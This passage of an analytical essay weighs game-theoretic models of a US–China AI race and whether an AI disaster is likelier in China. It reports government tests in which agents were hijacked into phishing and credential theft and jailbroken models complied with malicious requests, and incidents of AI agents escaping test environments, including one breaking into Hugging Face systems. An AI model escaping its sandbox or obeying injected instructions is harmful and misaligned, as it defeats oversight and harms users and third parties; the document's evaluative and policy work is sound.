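*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage, even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Destabilising new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes all worsen the outcome. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse and misaligned AI. In both RAND papers, cooperation depends on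 a shared danger, but neither paper measures how large that danger is.

Some people would reject the assumption that mutual restraint is better for both sides. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, two players who both moved unsafely earned more in each round than two who both moved safely, a structure called Deadlock. Only the risk of a setback at the end could make safety worthwhile. Two players who always moved safely could expect to earn 59 each over the whole race. Two who always moved unsafely could expect 61 if the maximum risk was 10%, but 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. Anyone who thinks that AI promises great benefits at a risk of a few per cent may see the real race as a Deadlock, and so see no reason to want a treaty.

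### The case that superintelligence is a trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman grant the racers' premises that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and chiefly concerned with survival. They argue that if these premises are true, racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile.

A rival might attack before the racing state finished building superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for that state to avoid this. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing. It might not know how far the project had got, but a project of that size would be hard to hide. Or it might still expect to win, in which case the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety. Good security does not solve the problem either,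 because it protects the lead from theft but gives a rival that cannot steal the research more reason to attack.

If these premises hold, loss of control is also more likely. Other states could keep up with gradual progress, so only a sudden leap in capability would give a decisive advantage. But a sudden leap would leave the least time to work out how to control the system. Like Rendall and colleagues, Katzke and Futerman warn that victory would concentrate power at home and could end American democracy.

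Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting game by giving each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two figures, but that contradicts their text and is presumably a slip.) If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, it can expect 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing, so it should hold back if *q* is above one-ninth, or about 11%. They therefore think that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

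The model's weak point is the payoff of 2 for racing alone, which Katzke and Futerman choose rather than derive. Much of the danger they describe comes from haste, and a state whose rival had stopped would not need to hurry. It could test its systems for longer and would have a better chance of controlling them. If that raised the payoff for racing alone to 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman could reply that the rival might still attack and that power would still be concentrated at home. But the rival would have to discover the project in time, and a leader who wanted more power at home would not see its concentration as a drawback.

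Another of their examples shows why trust matters. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cared only about survival would build. Restraint would make sense only if it cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

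*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely a disaster must be for the race to become a trust dilemma, in which each side does best to refrain from building if the other does too. Suppose that winning is worth *W*, losing is worth −*W*, a disaster is worth −*D*, and the value is zero if nobody builds. With a probability *P* of disaster, building alone is worth (1 − *P*)*W* − *PD*. This is less than zero, and so worse than mutual restraint, when *P* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). The threshold is 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

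The post is a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence cannot work for superintelligence. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but those who fear AI think that building a superintelligence is the same as "firing" it. A state that had held back could not retaliate afterwards, so Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%. According to the formula, his conclusion is right only if a disaster would be at most as bad as winning would be good.

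Ash's fear of being left behind still matters, because it raises how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back. At the threshold, a state should hold back only if it is certain that its rival will too. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and has a 20% chance of happening, the payoffs imply that the state must be 44% confident. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, it would need to be 62% confident. One reader of the post pointed out that people who hope superintelligence will save them from ageing and death may value winning very highly, which could raise their threshold far above 10%.

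### When holding back pays even if the rival races

In all these games, a side that knows its rival will race should race too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception. In its model, two states each choose to race or "pause". If the winner raced, its superintelligence has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, but if it paused, its system is completely safe. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *W* to its rival, and a catastrophe costs both states *C*. Racing helps a state as much as 0.15 of extra capability would, and *σ* sets how much chance affects who wins.

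Write *s* for the safety of a racing state, here 0.85, *b* for (1 − *s*)/*σ*, and *R* for the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. Pausing is then the better reply to a rival that pauses if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*b*))*R*/(1 − *s*) − 1,

and the better reply to a rival that races if

*C* ≥ *sW*(e^*b* − 1)*R*/(1 − *s*) − 1.

The formulas give these thresholds, with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1 unless the table states otherwise:

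| | Pause if the rival pauses, once *C* reaches | Pause even if the rival races, once *C* reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, more luck (*σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Equal rivals, smaller prize (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| A leader ahead by 0.2 | any cost | 1.4 |
| A follower behind by 0.2 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Two equal rivals face a prisoner's dilemma or something worse when *C* is below 1.6, and a trust dilemma when it is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each state should pause whatever the other does. A state that pauses alone still wins 18% of the time, and those wins are safe. Its restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. If a catastrophe is bad enough, that small reduction is worth more than the better odds of winning that the state gives up by pausing.

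A leader that is ahead by 0.2 still wins 62% of the time if it pauses and the follower races, so it loses less by pausing than an equal rival would. If *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower takes advantage by racing, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Above 3.6, both pause. The leader does not have to trust the follower, because it would pause whatever the follower did, and the follower can see that. This gives a country with a solid lead a stronger argument for unilateral restraint than the trust dilemma does.

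However, this argument supports careful development more than the moratorium that Roussel and colleagues have in mind. In their model, a state that pauses can still win, and even if both pause, one of them ends up with a perfectly safe superintelligence. A real moratorium would put off superintelligence altogether. If a paused state had no chance of winning, one state pausing alone would not reduce the risk, and the second column of thresholds would disappear.

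Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite open letters, polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. Most of the government actions they list date from 2023 and 2024, before the second Trump administration, and American polls are weak evidence of what the Chinese government believes. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe.

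### Two developers that can change speed

Real developers can watch each other and adjust. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each choose any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. Each firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1.

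There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may strike at any moment and end both firms' profits for good. The hazard, *λ*, is the rate at which disasters arrive, and it can increase as the leader moves further above the threshold. Before any disaster, a firm's profit is

exp(*α* × own capability − *β* × rival's capability),

so its own progress raises its profit at rate *α* and its rival's progress lowers it at rate *β*. Pacing, in this model, means advancing at exactly the rate *g*, along the threshold.

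In one example, *g* is 0.5, *α* is 1, *β* is 0.6, the discount rate is 0.5, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. Both firms start level, on the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If both pace, they move at half the speed and their profits grow at 0.2. Each firm's future profits are worth 1/(0.5 − 0.2) = 3.3 times its current profit if both pace, and 1/(0.5 − 0.4 + *λ*) times if both race. The two values are equal when *λ* is 0.2, which is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

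A second cutoff for the hazard is (1 − *g*)*α*, or 0.5. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader keeps to the threshold for a while, it gives up 0.5 of profit growth but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. The harm from the rival's progress does not affect this choice, because the rival races either way. If the hazard is above 0.5, the leader should slow down, so constant racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium.

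| Hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 3.3 | Racing only |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 3.3 | Pacing only |

With a hazard below 0.2, either firm can abandon pacing and be sure of getting at least what it would get if both raced, so no promise to pace would last. From 0.2 to 0.5, the firms are in something like a trust dilemma. Both prefer pacing, but if each expects the other to race, both will. One way to sustain pacing is a strict form of conditional restraint, in which each firm paces as long as the other does and races forever after any breach.

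These are very high risks. A hazard of 0.2 means an 18% chance of disaster in each unit of time, and 0.5 means 39%. But the cutoffs are proportional to how fast capability raises profits. If *α* and *β* were a tenth as large, the cutoffs would be 0.02 and 0.05. The firms in the model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

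Fiercer competition for customers does not make pacing harder in this model. If *β* rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the first cutoff falls from 0.2 to 0.05, because when both firms race, their gains mostly cancel out. The second cutoff stays at 0.5, which widens the range where the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Enmity has no such benefit in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Faster safety research also helps. If *g* rises to 0.75 with *β* at 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.25, because pacing then means giving up less growth.

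### Why a lone pause can pay

A firm that slows down alone can gain if its rival also fears the disaster. Suppose the leader is on the threshold with a small lead and begins to pace. The follower races until it draws level. Racing further would then take the follower above the threshold and put its own profits at risk. If pacing is better for the follower at that point, it slows down too, and the leader has given up its lead in exchange for lasting safety.

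The same step fails against a rival that never slows down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, which uses different figures from those above, racing at once is worth 0.3448 to the leader per unit of its current profit. Pacing until the rival catches up and then racing is worth 0.3396, about 1.5% less. A leader that is sure its rival will keep racing should therefore not pace. But the loss is small because the leader can start racing again, so even a modest chance that the rival would slow down in response could justify pacing.

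Fudenberg and Koh also show that a lone pause can limit a firm's losses in every equilibrium, including those where firms react to the whole history of the race. If one of two firms that are level pauses, the other alone decides how far the frontier moves above the safety threshold. That firm would lose its own profits in a disaster, so its self-interest partly protects the firm that paused. They apply this argument repeatedly to derive an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date. The limit requires a discount rate above *α* and a safety threshold that rises at more than half the top speed. The worked example meets neither condition.

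A pause can come too late to be worthwhile, because systems already above the threshold stay dangerous until safety catches up, and the firms lose growth in the meantime. With the figures above and a hazard of 0.3, the strategy calls for a joint pause only if the frontier is less than about 0.32 above the threshold, which means a wait of less than about 0.64 units of time. If the frontier is further ahead, both firms do better by racing on, even though they would have preferred to pace from the start.

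Cooperation between the firms also does not guarantee safety, because two profit-seeking firms that trust each other may agree to run a risk that the public would refuse. When the hazard lies between the two cutoffs and the firms give enough weight to future profits, as in the example with a hazard of 0.3, both can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

### Hidden models and slow detection

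All of this assumes that each firm can see what the other is doing, but developers often have more advanced models in-house than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that secretly breaks a pacing arrangement can then race for the whole lag before the rival reacts, and it keeps the lead it has built.

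In the worked example, the firms can sustain pacing at a hazard of 0.25 only if the lag is at most about 0.56 units of time. The limit rises to about 1.18 at a hazard of 0.3 and about 2.9 at 0.4. Once the hazard reaches 0.5, they can sustain pacing with any lag, but racing together also remains possible at every level of hazard. An outside evaluator who reported on unreleased models would shorten the lag, so a firm that wants its rival to hold back has a reason to open its own work to inspection.

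Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), shows how badly things can go without such openness. It opens with an exchange from January 2026. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said that he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh ask why such agreement in principle is not enough. In their model, a firm that stops can never start again. The danger comes only from advancing the frontier, so stopping ends it, and both firms keep earning from what they have already built.

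If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a predictable point. That point is at least as far as a monopolist would go, and no further than a firm would go if it wrongly believed that its rival was about to stop. Beyond it, each firm knows that if it stops, the other will too. But if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, a firm that stopped would fall behind before the other responded, and racing until disaster strikes can become an equilibrium.

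Trust matters as well as visibility. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm fears its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops, and they study a case in which each would prefer to stop at once if the other did. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, the firms may either stop immediately or race until disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, and could undo an arrangement that had relied on trust, because each firm is then tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough.

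### What the hopeful result depends on

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* is more hopeful than most models of AI races, mainly because its race has no finish line. Firms earn profits throughout, and one that falls behind can catch up. Tan's model has a prize for deploying first. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also have firms compete to be first, and they find that in a large enough market the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. If a few months of racing could bring a decisive advantage, a rival's threat to speed up later would not deter anyone, because by then it would be too late to catch up.

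The hopeful result also depends on who creates the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, risk depends only on the frontier, so a leader that keeps to the threshold removes all risk until someone overtakes it. If weaker developers can also cause a disaster, slowing down gives the leader less safety. The result also requires each firm to believe in the danger, because a follower that sees no hazard will not slow down when it catches up with the leader.

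Perhaps the most generous assumptions are that the threshold rises at a constant rate whatever the firms do, that everyone knows where it is, and that there is no risk below it. But if researchers need the newest models to make progress on safety, a slowdown would also make the threshold rise more slowly. With *g* at 0.25 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs in the example rise from 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.3 and 0.75, so the danger would have to be greater to sustain pacing. Nobody can yet measure how much capability is safe, and two developers that placed the threshold at different levels could each accuse the other of racing.

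Fudenberg and Koh model firms that maximise profits, and suggest only in a footnote that the results might also apply to the United States and China. Governments would lose far more than profits in a disaster, which should make them more willing to pace. But they also hide more from each other than companies do, and they worry about a lasting military defeat, which the model leaves out. Neither government directly controls how fast AI is developed in its country, so each would have to get its own companies to slow down before it could offer restraint to the other side.

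## Whether an AI disaster is likelier in China

Emery-Xu and colleagues assumed that autocracies worry less about an AI disaster than democracies do. Several analysts in Washington have similarly argued that China's political system makes an AI catastrophe more likely there than elsewhere. If they are right, an American slowdown could leave more of the most advanced AI work to the developers most likely to have an accident.

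### The claim and its mechanisms

In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argue that an AI disaster is likelier in China. They begin with Chernobyl, the worst nuclear catastrophe of the Cold War, which happened at an obscure Soviet power station in 1986 while the superpowers were worrying about each other's missiles. A flawed reactor and a series of operators' mistakes caused it, and the authorities' bungling made it worse. Drexel and Kelley fear that the rivalry over AI is drawing attention away from a similar danger in China.

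They gave their reasons in Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*. About four in five people in China were more hopeful than worried about AI, compared with 35% of Americans. Kelley attributed this optimism to a loose safety culture, a drive to do what Americans would not, and a history of mishandled crises that the state then made people forget. These causes concerned her, though she did not consider optimism dangerous in itself. Officials had harassed, detained and discredited people who warned about earlier health disasters, so she expected few people to speak up about AI.

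CNAS has since repeated the claim in two reports. In *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), Drexel and Caleb Withers wrote of the "outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China". They defined a catastrophe as an event that demands the highest level of state response and is unmanageable at first, such as a financial meltdown or a biological attack. They treated human extinction separately. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) judged that China's "deficient safety culture" was probably the greatest source of risk, despite the government's regulations. It concluded that spreading American AI might do more good than limited safety agreements with Beijing.

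*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) shifted the focus to what the Communist Party could do with advanced AI, and what hostile states or criminals could do with Chinese models that anyone can download. It mostly leaves aside AI that escapes control, because that danger may not be unique to Chinese systems. Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser, is now at CNAS, whose technology programme describes its purpose as securing America's edge in emerging technologies. All of these works recommend policies that would serve that purpose.

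The argument combines four mechanisms. State pressure for speed leaves developers less time for checks. Censorship of accidents prevents other developers from learning from them. Weak accountability lets careless managers carry on. Poor crisis management can let a small accident grow into a catastrophe, though it does not make accidents more likely.

China and the United States face similar pressure to develop AI quickly. China's latest Five-Year Plan lists AI first among frontier technologies, as Remler notes, but President Trump's AI Action Plan also begins with a race for dominance. Much of the haste in China is commercial. According to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), the country has nearly 1,000 large language models, and its industry has put significantly more resources than America's into agents, AI systems that act on their own. The argument that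 a disaster is more likely in China therefore depends mainly on censorship, accountability and crisis management.

### How well the precedents carry over

Chernobyl supports the point about censorship, since Soviet officials had hidden known faults in the reactor from its operators. But the Soviet state designed, owned and regulated its reactors in secret, whereas China's leading AI developers are companies, and foreigners can download many of their best models and look for faults. A company could much more easily hide an accident involving a model it had not released.

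In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University warn against comparing AI with nuclear technology at all. They argue that the two technologies differ in nature and in how they affect the world, and that a Cold War frame ignores every country except the two superpowers. Open societies have had nuclear disasters too. In 2011, three reactors melted down at Fukushima in Japan, a democracy with a free press.

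Drexel and Kelley also argued that haste had led China into disaster before. Its space and rail programmes offer examples. In February 1996 a Long March rocket crashed near its launch site at Xichang, and many outside observers doubted the official count of six dead. In July 2011 two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou and killed 40 people. Workers began to bury part of the wreckage, which caused an outcry online and in the newspapers. The government then published an investigation, punished officials and cut train speeds. Public anger could constrain a prestigious programme in 2011, but censors have since tightened their control of social media.

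Rockets and trains also fail often enough for engineers to learn from each accident, even when the public hears little about it. AI developers may have fewer chances to learn before an irreversible failure. Censorship could then matter more, because each near miss would be a more valuable warning.

In biotechnology, Drexel's example is the scientist He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls born that year. A Chinese court later sent him to prison, and the government tightened its rules. One ambitious man got past weak oversight, which makes the case closer to the unilateralist's curse than to Chernobyl. It is evidence that accountability was weak beforehand, but not that the state lets offenders carry on afterwards.

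The epidemics are the most relevant precedents. Kelley cites the doctors and journalists whom officials silenced in Wuhan at the start of COVID-19, and earlier whistleblowers who exposed SARS in 2002 and HIV-contaminated blood in the 1990s. Silencing a warning delays the response, and delay is critical when the harm is spreading. An AI agent copying itself across the internet would also do more damage the longer people took to respond, and an engineer who noticed it would face much the same choice as the doctors in Wuhan. If a superintelligent system had already escaped human control, however, a quick and honest response might make little difference.

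### Carelessness and exposure

Even if Chinese developers are more careless with any given system, the first disaster need not happen in China. It also depends on who has dangerous systems, and for how long. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing AI, has estimated how far behind China is. CAISI (2026) treated 35 models as students sitting the same examination, made up of tasks from 16 benchmarks. It gave each model an ability, *θ*, and each task a difficulty, *δ*, and fitted them to the results so that the chance of success is

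1/(1 + exp(−(*θ* − *δ*))).

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested by April 2026, was about eight months behind the American frontier on this measure. The gap was about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report.

The case that China is the likelier source of a disaster is stronger if alignment takes a long time to solve. Suppose that the United States develops dangerously capable systems eight months before China does, and that researchers solve alignment a year after the first such systems appear. American developers would handle dangerous systems for twelve months and Chinese developers for four, so Chinese developers would have to be three times as accident-prone per month to add as much risk. If solving alignment took three years, they would have to be only about 1.3 times as accident-prone.

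The lag matters less for the catastrophes that CNAS described in 2024, which could come from using less advanced AI in financial markets, laboratories or the control of nuclear weapons. The speed of adoption matters more for these, and China has made adoption a national goal. Remler recounts how OpenClaw, a program that lets AI models carry out everyday tasks for users, spread to millions of people in China in March 2026. Every major Chinese technology company launched its own version within days.

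Being behind can also make developers complacent. Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that Americans were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "feel the risks". But a follower can learn from the leader's accidents if the leader makes them public.

### What government testers found

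In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. One test measured how easily attackers could hijack an agent by giving it malicious instructions while it worked on another task. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, followed such instructions 12 times as often as agents running on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to drop its refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Remler writes in Just Security (2026) that one DeepSeek model helped with every request CAISI made about hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

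CAISI is not neutral. The AI Action Plan instructs it to test Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as evidence that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Still, the gap between 94% and 8% is too wide for a slanted choice of questions to explain. Open weights alone probably do not explain it either, because the American group included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

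The figures are out of date. Remler still cited the hijacking result in June 2026, more than a year after R1-0528 was released. A month later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gave a more mixed picture. In each scenario, CAISI tried the most effective of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none worked on Z.ai's model. When CAISI used an automated system that continually generated new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as closed American ones.

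GLM-5.2's record on misuse was also uneven. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used a jailbreak. But it never refused to write working attacks on software in ten tasks that did not mention a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models did, but much more often than American ones. Some of the gap with the American models may reflect how CAISI tested them, because it left their filters on but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any extra filters that Z.ai might apply to its online service.

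British officials joined CAISI to test Kimi K3, Moonshot's strongest model, and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) in July. In one test, each model attacked a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed one attempt in ten and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate set of 41 tasks, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which lets the attacker run any code on the target machine, while the best American models did so in about 20 tasks. The testers had turned off the outer safeguards on the closed American models, so these results compare only skill. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

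Chinese models are thus less capable than the best American ones and, on the whole, less well guarded. These differences matter most for misuse. The tests measure whether a model will help a criminal and whether outsiders can turn it against its user. Loss of control depends on whether a model would deceive its makers and how carefully they use it before release, which the tests don't measure.

Accidents provide a little evidence about whether an AI disaster is likelier in China. NDTV's *Explained*, a Reuters report, says that the Chinese model Kimi K3 got past the limits of a British testing environment in August 2026. The Korea Times reports a similar finding by Frontier Security, an American company. But in the most serious known escape, in July, agents from the American company OpenAI broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

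### What the companies publish

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven experts graded them, including Yi Zeng, who heads a safety institute in Beijing. They used evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. The overall scores run from 0 to 4.3:

| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
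|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D− | F |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

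The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74, which supports the claim that Chinese developers are less careful. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is almost twice as large as the gap between the two national averages. Mistral came last even though it works under European law, with a free press and independent courts. If the least careful developer determines the risk for everyone, the lowest American score, xAI's, matters more than the highest, and it is not far above DeepSeek's.

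The index relies heavily on what companies disclose, so it cannot reliably distinguish a careless company from a secretive one. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey. All three Chinese companies got an F for risk assessment, where they had disclosed little or nothing for the experts to grade. None has published a safety framework, which explains how a company will handle dangerous capabilities. Z.ai and Alibaba avoided an F for frameworks partly because they have dedicated safety teams. But the institute thinks the ratings of all three companies largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own safety leadership. One reviewer called leaving everything to the government "complete passivity".

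Remler goes further in Just Security, writing that Chinese developers neither test their models rigorously nor publish extensive documentation. The evidence that they publish little is strong. Z.ai, for example, reported no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on hacking skills, hijacking or safeguards. But a company that publishes no tests may still have run some. Some Chinese developers also discuss risks publicly. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a recent paper warning that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". The Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about misaligned behaviour, and Z.ai with building some safety research into its products.

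Western governments have done little to fill the gap. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get its own assessment from Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023. Remler recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stalled inside the government.

### What open weights change

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch how people use it, cut off an abuser and fix a fault for everyone at once. It can do none of this with copies that people have downloaded. Because its model ran on its own systems, Anthropic was able to find a group, probably Chinese, using it for an almost fully automated hacking campaign. Remler points out that if the hackers had run a Chinese model on their own machines, nobody else could have seen its output or shut it off.

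Users can also remove the refusals from a downloaded model, so CAISI treats its results for GLM-5.2 as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse it. For an expert attacker, it hardly matters whether an open-weight model originally refused 8% of malicious requests or 92%. Publishing the weights affects the danger more than the quality of the refusals does, although refusals still hinder less skilled users.

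Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, quotes the British institute's estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. In tests of hacking skills, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An American company that restricts a dangerous capability may therefore have only about half a year before people can download something similar. Society can use that time to fix its software, but a slowdown by the Americans alone might shorten the gap.

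The comparison with Soviet secrecy leaves out some benefits of open weights. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers without Z.ai's permission, and no censor could suppress what it found. Open weights also help defenders, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after finding more tightly restricted American models less useful. American companies publish weights too, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but the strongest open models now come from China.

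The important decisions for preventing a loss of control come before a model is released, because a system could escape while its developer is still training it or using it internally.

### What China's rules are for

On paper, China constrains its AI developers more than the United States does. Before releasing an AI product to the public, they must register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, supply documentation and pass a security assessment. Regulators can also demand access to training data and model parameters. Remler calls this system an instrument of political control that is "not about safety in the Western sense". The rules require AI to reflect "socialist core values", and the government's 2025 safety framework lists "challenges to existing social order" among the risks.

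CAISI measured the results of such control in Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model of November 2025. When CAISI asked it political questions in Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points. The figure was 7% in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. This suggests that Moonshot shaped the model most where Chinese regulators and users would see it, though Chinese training data could also explain part of the difference. Regulators who can make models cautious about politics could probably make them cautious about pathogens too. GLM-5.2's answers on biology suggest that Chinese regulators have not yet demanded as much caution on that subject as the leading American companies demand of themselves.

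Remler's description is incomplete, because the Chinese authorities have also written about loss of control for several years. A safety framework issued in September 2024 under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle. A third version, released in September 2026, warned that AI had begun to show a self-accelerating trend that could take it beyond human control. None of this has an obvious use in censorship. But these frameworks only set out principles, and it can take years for anyone to turn a principle into a test that a model can fail.

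Some of the principles are becoming rules. China has begun to write more specific requirements for AI agents, according to NDTV, and Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, said in August 2026 that the country was speeding up research into a broader AI law. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes a system of duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated. The registry covers only products for the public, so a company could avoid registering a model it used only internally, perhaps to help build the model's successor. Many researchers expect a loss of control to begin with such internal use.

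In early 2025, Chinese universities and research institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. It connects existing institutions and represents them abroad, but cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Brian Tse, who runs the safety research group Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ in how they frame and rank them.

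In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). But some readers took the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it did not call for anyone to slow down.

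The security establishment ranks the dangers differently. The September essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, does not mention extinction, according to Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China*. Chen ranked threats to social stability, such as deepfakes and influence campaigns, first and cyberattacks second. The two essays show that Chinese officials can now discuss human extinction in public, but not that they would slow AI development to avoid it.

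Kelley was probably right when she said in 2023 that relatively few people in China were speaking about the dangers of AI, but that is no longer true. Drexel doubted whether those who do speak have any influence, and that is still in doubt.

### The United States by comparison

American AI companies face different constraints. Chatham House writes that Washington currently prefers to shield its AI industry from any regulation, and the leading companies mostly chose the safety rules they follow. The government can still intervene, as it did in June 2026, when the Commerce Department cited national security and ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release. But much of the pressure comes from people outside government. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged. Journalists have exposed practices companies had kept quiet,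 and the Future of Life Institute used their reporting in its grades of AI companies.

The protection is patchy. The institute found that Meta had enforced an agreement barring a critic from disparaging the company. It also noted that outside testing of OpenAI's models finished only after the company had used them broadly in-house for a time, so internal use is a blind spot in America as well as in China.

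Lawsuits and press coverage mostly come after something has gone wrong. They can make later accidents less likely, which gives the United States a real advantage in preventing the kinds of failure that happen many times on a small scale before they cause a disaster. A mandatory test before release could in principle prevent even the first disaster, which is an advantage of the Chinese system if officials test for the right things. Neither country yet has both independent scrutiny and compulsory tests for catastrophic risks.

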